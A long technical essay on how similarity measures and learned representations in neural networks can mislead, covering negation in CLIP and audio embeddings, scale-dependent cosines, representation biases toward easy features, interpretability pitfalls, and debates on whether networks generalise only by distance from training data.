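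A harder test is to identify the right paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with antonyms. The general-purpose embedding models averaged 58.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Embeddings built on large language models were not reliably better. One based on Qwen2 7B reached 81.8%, but two others scored 58.5% and 55.0%.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the task. Someone searching for articles about a drug may want both those reporting that it works and those reporting that it doesn't, so placing a sentence close to its negation is useful. The same closeness is harmful when distance is used to judge whether an answer is correct. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared several sentences with a reference answer. A language model's answer was the most similar, and the negation of the reference answer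 came second. An automatic grader that accepted any answer above a similarity threshold could therefore accept one that contradicted the reference.

Negation causes the same problem in models that embed sound. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tested eight models that place recordings and descriptions in one space. Each question offered four descriptions of a recording, and the model's answer was the description whose embedding was closest to the recording's. On one dataset, the models chose correctly 67–85% of the time when the right description named sounds that were present, but only 0.2–1.1% of the time when it said that a sound was absent. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

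Scores that low require a consistent mistake. If a recording contains rain but no thunder, a model that ignores "no" will score the false description "there is no rain" higher than the true one "there is no thunder", because the recording contains rain.

To check the cause, Kuan and Lee built 1,000 pairs of recordings that differed only in whether one sound was present. Changing "with" to "with no" in a description moved its embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds. On average, descriptions that said the sound was absent matched the recording containing it better than the one without it.

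### Negation that the score does not use

An embedding can place a sentence close to its negation and still encode the difference between them. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked for this difference in CLIP by ranking everyday photographs on their similarity to phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog". The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. For a "no" phrase, a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it only 11.2% of the time.

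They then split the embedding of the "no" phrase into one part along the embedding of the object's name and another perpendicular to it. Because the similarity is a dot product, the score is the sum of the two parts' contributions. The object's part contributes most, so a photograph of a dog scores highly for "no dog". When the researchers amplified the perpendicular part, photographs without the object scored higher in up to 66% of comparisons instead of about 12%. CLIP's text embedding therefore contains information about negation, but that information has too little effect on the score.

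The same method failed for "neither A nor B", where the perpendicular part itself gave higher scores to photographs containing the objects, and amplifying it didn't help. So the claim that CLIP encodes negation holds for excluding one object, but not for every kind of exclusion.

Converting CLIP's score for "dog" into a probability p and using 1 − p as the score for "no dog" works much better, without changing the network. Photographs without the object then scored higher in 88.7% of comparisons. This method reverses the ranking for "dog", so it works as well as CLIP detects the object.

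For longer queries, a language model first splits the query into its parts. Here are invented probabilities for the query "umbrella and no person":

| Picture | Umbrella | Person | Average of the two | Umbrella and no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an umbrella | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Umbrella alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP's scores behave much like the plain average, which ranks the wrong picture first. The last column replaces the person's probability with 1 − p and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. The method uses the difference between the two averages to correct CLIP's original score. On a test of choosing between two captions for a picture, this raised accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%. Accuracy was 76.0% when CLIP was poor at detecting one of the objects.

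### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

CLIP learns by comparing cosine similarities, but people also apply the cosine to embeddings trained in other ways. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a linear recommendation model that gives every user and every item an embedding. The dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts how much the user will like the item. After training, people often use the cosine between two items' embeddings to measure how similar the items are.

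Two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Now multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Item B | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| A user | (2, 3) | (0.2, 3) |
| User's predicted score for A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| User's predicted score for B | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
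| Cosine of A and B | 0 | 99/101 = 0.98 |

Every prediction stays the same, yet two unrelated items have become almost identical. Stretching the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.98. In general, multiplying the first coordinate by s gives

cosine = (s² − 1)/(s² + 1),

which can take any value between −1 and 1. Euclidean distance has the same weakness. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold moves A and B from 2 apart to 20 apart.

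The way the model penalises large numbers in training determines whether this freedom exists. Let X be the table of which users chose which items, XA the user embeddings and B the item embeddings. Two common objectives are

||X − XABᵀ||² + λ||ABᵀ||² and
||X − XABᵀ||² + λ(||XA||² + ||B||²).

The first objective depends only on the product ABᵀ, which rescaling leaves unchanged, so training does not determine the scale. If there are as many dimensions as items, one of the permitted scalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so each item resembles only itself. The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. Its solution therefore has definite cosines, but Steck and colleagues point out that these are not necessarily good measures of similarity.

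"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three scalings of one trained model gave very different cosine similarities between the items. The paper predicts similar problems in deep networks, but its proof covers only linear models. The proof also doesn't explain CLIP's errors, because CLIP uses cosines to make its predictions, and rescaling one of its dimensions would change those cosines.

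### A few dimensions that dominate

A related problem occurs in language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined the 768-dimensional vectors that four models compute for each word in a passage. The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed.

The table shows one late layer of each model. The last two columns show how much of the variation in cosine similarity can still be predicted after removing the largest one or three dimensions and using only the rest.

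| Model and layer | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Predictable without the largest | Without the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

If one dimension of an embedding is large but nearly constant, it raises the cosine similarity between all words without changing which pairs are most similar. If it is large and varies from word to word, it also changes which pairs are most similar. Removing one of BERT's 768 dimensions produced similarities almost unrelated to the original ones. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

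Next they set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text, and they did not dominate the predictions. A dimension can therefore determine which words look similar while having relatively little effect on how the model uses them. How easily a network learns a feature can also affect how much of the representation that feature takes up.

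The remedy was to subtract each dimension's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary by the same amount. Cosine similarity then agreed better with people's ratings of words. This is a milder version of the whitening that helped with spurious correlations, since it doesn't remove correlations between dimensions. The four models are from 2018 and 2019, and their training didn't compare word vectors by cosine, so newer models trained with cosine comparisons may not have dimensions this extreme.

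### How this resembles a shortcut

CLIP is trained to assign a picture a higher similarity to its own caption than to the captions of other pictures in the same batch. Suppose two photographs show a dog on a beach, with the dog facing left in one and right in the other, and both captions say "a dog on a beach". Giving both photographs the same embedding doesn't make it any harder to choose the right captions, so the training objective doesn't stop the network from discarding the direction the dog faces.

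Shortcut learning could also explain why models fail on negation. Captions usually describe what is in a picture or recording, so a model can match them well by adding up the things they mention. This shortcut fails when someone searches for rain without thunder. In the experiments with sound, adding a sound to exclude to each query lowered the share of searches that ranked the right recording first from 34.1% to 26.1% on one dataset.

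Training on negated captions has had mixed results, so a lack of such captions may not be the whole cause of the problem. The best fine-tuned version of CLIP that Alshehri and colleagues tested chose the right caption 73.2% of the time, up from 58.3%. But when five fine-tuned versions ranked photographs for "no" phrases, they ranked a photograph without the object higher in at most 19.0% of comparisons. Either fine-tuning came too late to undo what CLIP had learned, or a single similarity score makes negation hard to learn.

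The arbitrary cosines in the recommendation model are closer to underspecification. The model may predict well, but it is a mistake to then use its embeddings for a comparison that the training objective left undetermined.

### Other ways to compare

One response is to train embeddings for the similarity that the task requires. Steck and colleagues recommend training with cosine similarity if people will later use it to compare the embeddings, or standardising the data before training. CLIP shows that choosing the right similarity measure is not enough, because the training data must also contain examples that differ in the detail that matters.

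A small number of such examples can help even without retraining the network. Cao used sentences with paraphrases and negations to find the embedding dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations, and gave those dimensions more weight. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on the harder negation test rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. Cao suggests using the weights only for tasks where negation matters and keeping the original embeddings for the rest.

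Subtracting the unwanted meaning is less reliable. Kuan and Lee subtracted a fifth of the embedding for "thunder" from the embedding of a query such as "rain without thunder". This raised one model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 43.5% to 54.5%, but the other seven models improved by at most 3.5 points on the same dataset. Searches over the whole collection hardly improved.

Another option is to replace the distance with a learned function. Zhang and colleagues used their human judgements to learn a weight for each filter, which improved agreement with people by 0.3 to 1.5 points on images from real image-processing software. Adjusting the whole network worked better on distortions like those in training but carried over less well to that software, so a learned comparison can evidently overspecialise too. DCSM compares every part of a picture with every word of a caption and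 learns how to score the result. In tests by Alshehri and colleagues, it chose the right caption 53.6% of the time, less often than ordinary CLIP, and was also worse at ordinary searches.

The last option, reranking, uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. A slower model then reads the query together with each candidate and ranks the candidates. Current language models suit this task when negation matters, because they are highly accurate on the recent NLI examples. Running such a model on every item in a large collection would take a lot of computation, whereas a search engine can compute the embeddings once and store them. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search found, so it can't help if a search for beaches without people returns a hundred pictures that all contain people.

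## Features that are used equally but stored unequally

Researchers also use distances between representations to work out what a network is doing. They often assume that the features which separate inputs most also matter most to the network's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks that had to output several features at once.

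In most experiments on shortcuts, two features predict the same label, so a network can neglect one. Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output and made the features statistically independent. In most of their experiments, they trained the networks until accuracy on new examples was above 95% for every feature.

### One easy and one hard feature

The simplest network was fully connected, with hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and each input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry in the list. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which extends XOR to four inputs. Knowing three of those four entries doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd. The remaining entries were noise.

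To measure how strongly the network stored a feature, the team used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value alone. The feature's share of the variance is

R² = 1 − (mean squared distance between representations and their predictions) / (mean squared distance between representations and their overall average).

The share is large when inputs with different values of the feature have representations that are far apart, compared with the overall spread.

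*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper about neuroscience, describes a network that output both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly on new inputs. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance, and the hard one for only about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

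Suppose a network stores an easy feature as +3 or −3 in one coordinate and a hard feature as +1 or −1 in a second. Two items that differ only in the easy feature have a squared distance of 6² = 36, while two that differ only in the hard feature have a squared distance of 2² = 4. If all four combinations are equally common, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. But a linear readout that divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged recovers both features perfectly. The distances indicate how strongly the network stores each feature, not how much its outputs rely on it.

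Strongly stored features are still less affected by noise. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates, the readout gets the easy feature wrong about 0.1% of the time and the hard one about 16%.

How strongly a network stores a feature also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly preferred the easy feature. In the small example, if both features always match the new label, the max-margin rule has a weight of 0.3 on the easy feature and 0.1 on the hard one. The easy feature then contributes 0.9 to every margin and the hard feature only 0.1, much as if someone had amplified the easy feature in the input.

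### What changes the shares

Networks learn easy features first, so the gap could come from the order of learning rather than from complexity. To separate these explanations, the team trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature had the larger share at first, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than when the network was trained on both features from the start.

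The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR by checking that "X or Y" is true and "X and Y" is false, or by checking whether either "X but not Y" or "Y but not X" is true. A network may store these intermediate results, and a regression on the final answer can miss them. The team repeated the regression using every possible pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features at the same time. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases it reversed slightly.

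This second measure can overstate the hard feature's share of the variance, because it includes any information about the relevant inputs, whether or not the network uses it. Even before training, these input patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did.

Features present in 10% of the examples also had smaller shares than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the examples and moves the representation by a distance D, it adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This is 0.25D² for the common feature and 0.09D² for the rare one, so the rare feature would have a smaller share even if the network moved the representation by the same distance for both.

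In transformers that output eight features one after another, the features output earlier generally had larger shares in the part of the network that produces the outputs. Features with more possible answers also seemed to have larger shares. For example, when transformers answered questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun had a larger share than whether it was singular or plural.

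The table shows which features had the largest shares near the output in different networks.

| Network | What it reported | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One input, and whether the sum of four others was odd | The single input |
| Transformer | Eight yes-or-no facts about a string of letters | The simpler facts |
| Transformer | Five properties of a string of brackets | The type of the first bracket |
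| Transformer | Properties of English sentences | The identity of the nouns |
| Convolutional, without skip connections | An object's colour, texture and shape | Colour |
| ResNet-18 | An object's colour, texture and shape | Shape |

ResNet-18 is an exception because it learned colour first and shape last, yet shape had the largest share. When the pictures contained two more objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture had larger shares than shape. Some fully connected networks also ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when training switched off random units. A feature's share is therefore not a reliable sign of how hard it was to learn. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data.

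### Comparing networks with each other and with brains

Representational similarity analysis is a common way to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlate the two sets of distances. Here are the squared distances in three invented networks. A and B compute exactly the same outputs, but C can't output the hard feature.

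| The two inputs differ in | A: easy ±3, hard ±1 | B: easy ±1, hard ±3 | C: easy ±3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature only | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Easy feature only | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 36 |

When the inputs are all four combinations of the features, A's correlation is −0.32 with B and 0.99 with C. The analysis therefore makes A look almost identical to C, a network that can't do half of its task.

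Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. Networks trained to output two hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained to output only easy ones. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

The gap between what a network computes and how it represents its inputs can be much larger. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks can have almost any hidden representation without changing their outputs. In one example, they arranged the representations of the inputs in the shape of an elephant. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units that don't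 affect the output can change the distances between representations without changing the function. The similarity between a ReLU network and any other system can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 if the network is wide enough and the test inputs are few compared with their dimensions.

These proofs show what is possible but don't establish what training produces. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a network that computes a function with the smallest possible weights can have only one set of similarities. Each unit's response then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Braun and colleagues found that linear networks robust to random changes in their weights are also restricted in how they can represent a task. However, Lampinen and colleagues report that unequal shares generally persist under weight decay, which penalises large weights.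 The proof about small weights concerns individual units, so it does not guarantee equal shares for an easy feature and a hard one that needs many units.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Networks with nearly identical representations by its measures also behave alike, although networks that behave alike often have different representations. A high score on another measure still doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Networks A and C, for example, have a correlation of 0.99 even though C lacks one of A's features, because that feature contributes so little to the distances in A.

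The 2025 paper suggests that unequal shares may help explain why very different AI models match brain activity about equally well. If easy features dominate all the models, the comparison may mostly measure those features. Researchers also often use the match between two people's brains as the best score a model could achieve. But if two people store a hard feature in incompatible ways, the feature counts as noise, and a model could reach the maximum score without computing it. This is still speculative, because we don't know whether brains favour easy features the way these models do.

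### Interpreting a network by its main directions

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which representations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few to simplify a network or plot its representations. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two directions of their fully connected network, its accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. In plots of the first two directions, the representations formed clear clusters for the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one. Each easy feature they added to the task pushed the hard feature one place further down the list of directions.

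Directions with little variance can matter in language models too. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced the representations in the middle of GPT-2 from 768 dimensions to the eight with the most variance. These kept about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. This test removed 760 directions at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them was important. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a test of a single direction in a network that controlled where an agent stopped. The network's sixth direction had only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed reduced performance by 93% when there was no cue.

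A direction can also have high variance without affecting the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break representations down into more interpretable features, usually minimise squared reconstruction error, and this rewards them for capturing high-variance directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on behaviour after the first position in the text. A standard autoencoder used 593 features for this direction, while a version trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two.

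Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. The fully connected network had 64 units in its last hidden layer but only two outputs, so at most two directions in that layer could affect the outputs. Equal weighting would make the other 62 count just as much.

### What probes and interventions add

Probes are simple classifiers, like the ones that recovered patients' sex and race from X-ray models' representations. They can detect a weakly stored feature that a plot would miss, such as the one stored as ±1 in the small example, but they can't show whether the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

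Interventions test more directly whether a network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average representations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change, which is consistent with the small example, where its coordinate of ±1 is closer to zero than the easy feature's ±3.

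But researchers first have to choose what to change, often using methods that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. So an intervention can show that a feature matters, but not that researchers have found every feature that matters.

Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word for unequal shares, since the shares reflect real differences between the features and affect how easily noise can change the outputs. They argue that the shares still bias researchers' conclusions. The strongly stored features matter to the network, so researchers can be right about the features they find and still miss something important.

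### Clusters as evidence of a shortcut

Suppose the coordinate stored as ±3 is the hospital that took an X-ray, and the one stored as ±1 is the disease. The representations form two clusters, one for each hospital, whether the output uses only the hospital coordinate or only the disease coordinate. The clusters therefore can't show whether the network uses the shortcut. This is also why retraining the last layer can reduce reliance on image backgrounds without moving any of the representations.

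The clusters matter more when distance determines the prediction, as it did for the pathology classifiers that used nearest neighbours. The clusters can also make it easy for any new classifier trained on the same representations to use the hospital as a shortcut.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's internal layers reveal a shortcut. They added an artificial microscope border to some photographs of skin lesions. A network trained without the border still encoded it in its early layers but filtered it out before the output. In a network trained with the border on 40% of melanoma photographs, the border remained prominent up to the output.

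Probes were misleading here. As the team strengthened the correlation between the border and melanoma in the test pictures, the border's importance in the first network, as measured by a probe, rose, although that network could not have learned to use the border. If most pictures with the border show melanoma, any representation that identifies melanoma also helps to predict the border.

Their own method calculates how much of each layer's variance a feature explains after accounting for the label and other known features. It gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the first network's last two layers. But the method still measures importance by variance, so a small share in a middle layer doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. The share is more informative at the output, because no later layer can discard the feature or give it more weight.

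Rane and colleagues recommend confirming such results with other tests. In a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, their method identified sex as a shortcut. When they retrained the network on a subset of the data in which sex did not predict drinking, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (chance is 50%). The smaller training set may explain some of the drop. Editing the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers, avoids this problem because it doesn't require retraining the network.

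## Do neural networks generalise only by distance from training examples?

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples closest to a new input and copies their labels. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argues that deep networks do something similar without storing the examples. If so, they should fail on any input far from their training data, and shortcuts are one form of this broader weakness.

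### Comparison by distance and comparison by program

Chollet set out the argument in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), a post on the Keras blog. Each layer of a network applies a simple, smooth transformation to a vector, because gradient descent requires differentiable functions. Training fits the outputs at the training examples, and the smooth function interpolates between them.

The fullest recent version is in *Future of AI*, a chapter in the third edition of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which covers events up to March 2025. It distinguishes two ways of recognising that things are alike:

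- By distance. Someone who has seen many beetles sorts them into groups and forms a typical picture of each. A new beetle belongs to the group whose typical picture it most resembles. This is quick and approximate, and it takes many examples.
- By program. A programmer notices that two pieces of code have exactly the same structure and replaces them with one general function. This is slow and exact, and two examples can be enough.

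Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the first and almost unable to do the second. Another chapter, *Fundamentals of ML*, explains when comparison by distance works. The data must lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs, so that points between two examples also make sense, and the training examples must cover that surface densely. Handwritten digits lie on such a surface, since one digit can morph into another through a series of digit-like pictures.

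Arithmetic doesn't generalise by distance from examples, because a small change to a sum can change every digit of the answer. For example, 4,998 + 1 is 4,999, but 4,999 + 1 is 5,000. Chollet reports that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional mistakes. Similarly, a network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers and has to be retrained from scratch to sort ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

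Chollet claims that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size can do the task or training won't find one that can. This is compatible with some networks being able to represent programs.

### A parabola outside its training range

*No shortcuts to knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that AI needs to learn programs. It reports an experiment that fits neural networks to noisy values of x² for x between −50 and 100. Their predictions are accurate inside that range but diverge from the parabola outside it, even with 10,000 training points. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula instead of adjusting weights, recovers the parabola and extrapolates correctly.

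The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units. A ReLU network's output as a function of x consists of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line after the last bend. If the network matches x² up to x = 100 and then keeps its slope there of 200, it predicts 10,000 + 200 × 100 = 30,000 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. At x = 1,000, it predicts 190,000 instead of 1,000,000.

A method that predicted by closeness to training examples would do worse than the ReLU network, which at least continues the trend. With a Gaussian kernel of width 10, the similarity between x = 200 and the nearest training example is e^(−50), so the prediction drops to about 0.

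The straight-line rule is a shortcut in the usual sense, since it passes any test drawn from the training range. Another 10,000 points from the same range wouldn't help. Those points would also fit a function that follows x² up to 100 and then stays flat, so they don't prove that the curve is a parabola. Symbolic regression finds x² because it is a short formula in the language the method searches, and a network with a unit that squares its input could find it too. The example is therefore good evidence about the inductive bias of common networks, but weaker evidence about gradient descent in general.

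### Which distance?

The claim that networks generalise by distance depends on what they are supposed to compare.

| What is close | Where the idea appears | Is the distance Euclidean? |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | Nearest neighbours in raw pixels | Yes, if that is the measure someone chooses; for a network's own behaviour, only roughly |
| Two representations | Chollet's smooth surface | Only over short stretches |
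| Two gradients | The kernel theorem below | Yes, at fixed weights, in a space with one dimension per weight |

An untrained wide fully connected network treats inputs of equal length alike if the Euclidean distance between them is small, as the kernel calculation for large features showed. This no longer holds with pooling layers, and training can change it too. Chollet doesn't defend the claim that networks generalise by distance between inputs. The pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit, so a straight line between two inputs usually leaves the surface where the data lie.

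Distance along a curved surface approximately equals Euclidean distance only for nearby points. On a circle of radius 1, two points 10 degrees apart are about 0.17 apart measured either straight across or around the edge, but opposite points are 2 apart straight across and 3.14 around the edge. Distances between learned representations can also fail to reflect differences in meaning, as CLIP's treatment of "no dog" showed.

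One of Chollet's examples shows why the choice of distance matters. An ImageNet classifier labels a leopard-print sofa "leopard", and *Future of AI* explains this by the absence of sofas from the training data. But ImageNet has a class for sofas, called "studio couch". The picture is close to the sofas in shape and to the leopards in texture, so distance can't predict the label without a weight for each feature. The experiments with cue-conflict images were an attempt to measure those weights.

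### Every trained network as a kernel machine

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the claim a mathematical form. A kernel machine predicts by adding up the training examples' contributions, each in proportion to its similarity to the new input. The proof builds on the training step described earlier:

1. In one small step on all the training examples, the output on a new input x changes by −η[g₁k(x, x₁) + … + g_n k(x, x_n)]. Here k is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the network's gradients at two inputs, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i.
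2. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the difference between the final and the initial output.
3. As the steps become infinitely small, the final output is

f(x) = b(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_n K(x, x_n).

K is the path kernel, the sum of the tangent kernel over training. The term b(x) is the untrained network's output, and each aᵢ is an average of −gᵢ, weighted by the tangent kernel at each moment.

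Domingos concludes that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and match new inputs against it. That would explain why they are unreliable on inputs far from their training examples, and it casts doubt on the usual view that they discover new representations.

The theorem is correct, but it only weakly supports this conclusion. Its coefficients depend on the input x, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

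A model with a single weight, f(x) = w·x², illustrates the difficulty. Suppose w starts at 0 and the model is trained on one example, x = 10 with the target 100. The gradient with respect to w is x², so the kernel of x and 10 is 100x² throughout training. The theorem then gives f(x) = a · 100x², where the constant a includes a factor for the length of training. Fitting the example makes this x². The model is therefore a kernel machine with one training example, and if the true function is x², it is right for every x, however far from 10.

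In this kernel, the similarity between 10 and 200 is 4,000,000, while that between 10 and 11 is 12,100. If we divide by the lengths of the gradients, as cosine similarity does, all nonzero inputs have a similarity of 1 to each other. The model extrapolates because its designer built in the right formula. But the theorem applies both to this model and to a network that fails beyond x = 100, so it can't rule out that a network has learned a rule.

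Domingos gives the similar example of a sine wave, whose peaks can all be close in gradient space however far apart they are as inputs. Saying that two inputs are "close in gradient space" can mean little more than that training changes the network's output on both in the same way.

### Learning whether a count is odd

Courtois and colleagues chose a task with a known exact rule. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs images, to fill in the inside of a shape given its outline. A simple program can do this by moving along each row from left to right, counting the outline pixels passed so far, and filling each pixel where the count is odd. The U-Net reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training. But on one more complicated shape, the overlap between its answer and the correct one was only 51% of their combined area, so it had evidently not learned the program.

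They then reduced the problem to strings of 128 zeros and ones. At each position, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to the correct outputs, because changing one digit moves the input by only 1 but reverses every later output.

The team designed a convolutional network that could carry out the exact rule and trained it on 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible strings with ten ones. On strings with twenty ones, its error was about 10⁻⁷. Gradient descent had found a discrete rule that worked outside the training distribution.

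Small changes to the design prevented this:

- A width of 2 is enough to represent the rule, but networks narrower than 8 never learned it unless their weights started very close to the solution.
- Enlarging the filter in one layer stopped the network from learning the rule at any width.
- Adding many more layers led to an approximate solution, whose error rose from about 10⁻⁴ on strings with four ones to 10⁻² on strings with twenty.

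These results contradict the claim that training a network can only produce interpolation, but they support the weaker claim that training often fails to find a program that the network could represent.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The designers of that network had the solution in mind, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that found an algorithm nobody had planned. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In the main experiment, the clock had 113 numbers and the network trained on about 30% of all pairs.

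Distance between inputs doesn't help here either. The input represents each number as a separate symbol, equivalent to a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so any two different numbers are √2 apart. The training pairs closest to a new pair share one number with it and differ in the other, so none of them has the same sum as the new pair. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore get all the new pairs wrong.

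The transformer instead turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. Going past 360 degrees on a circle wraps round automatically, just as the sum does. For a clock with P numbers, the score for a possible answer c to a + b is a sum of terms of the form

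cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P),

where the frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle. All the terms reach their maximum of 1 at the right answer. The table shows how two frequencies would score some answers to 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the wrong answer 3 scores almost as high as the right one, but the second frequency cancels 3's high score. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers used between three and eight frequencies.

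Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by examining the weights and removing individual frequencies. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular algorithm, and finally discarded the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only late in training, a pattern called grokking.

Modular multiplication seems to work similarly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer multiplied numbers by treating them as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1. Earlier researchers found no tidy algorithm because they had looked for the frequencies used in addition.

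The circular algorithm involves the distance between the computed sum and each possible answer, not the distance from training examples. On a circle, a higher cosine means a smaller Euclidean distance, so the answer closest to the sum gets the highest score.

Chollet can accept some of this, since *Future of AI* grants that a continuous surface can, to an extent, represent a discrete program. The transformer was also trained on nearly a third of all possible questions, which is a dense sample, and it has no symbols for numbers beyond 112. Its success is therefore strong evidence that networks can learn algorithms, but weak evidence about whether they can extrapolate. Other networks trained on the same task have learned different algorithms, depending on their architecture and training settings.

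### What scale can change

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern presents the optimistic view that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities as they are trained with more data and computation. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier network when OpenAI announced it in 2020, and the benefits of scale continued. "No shortcuts to knowledge" sets out to rebut this view.

*No shortcuts to knowledge* argues that programs generalise in a way that deep learning can't, however large the networks get. It attributes shortcuts to networks being "easy to vary". A flexible function can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has found the process that produced the data, and more of the same data wouldn't change this.

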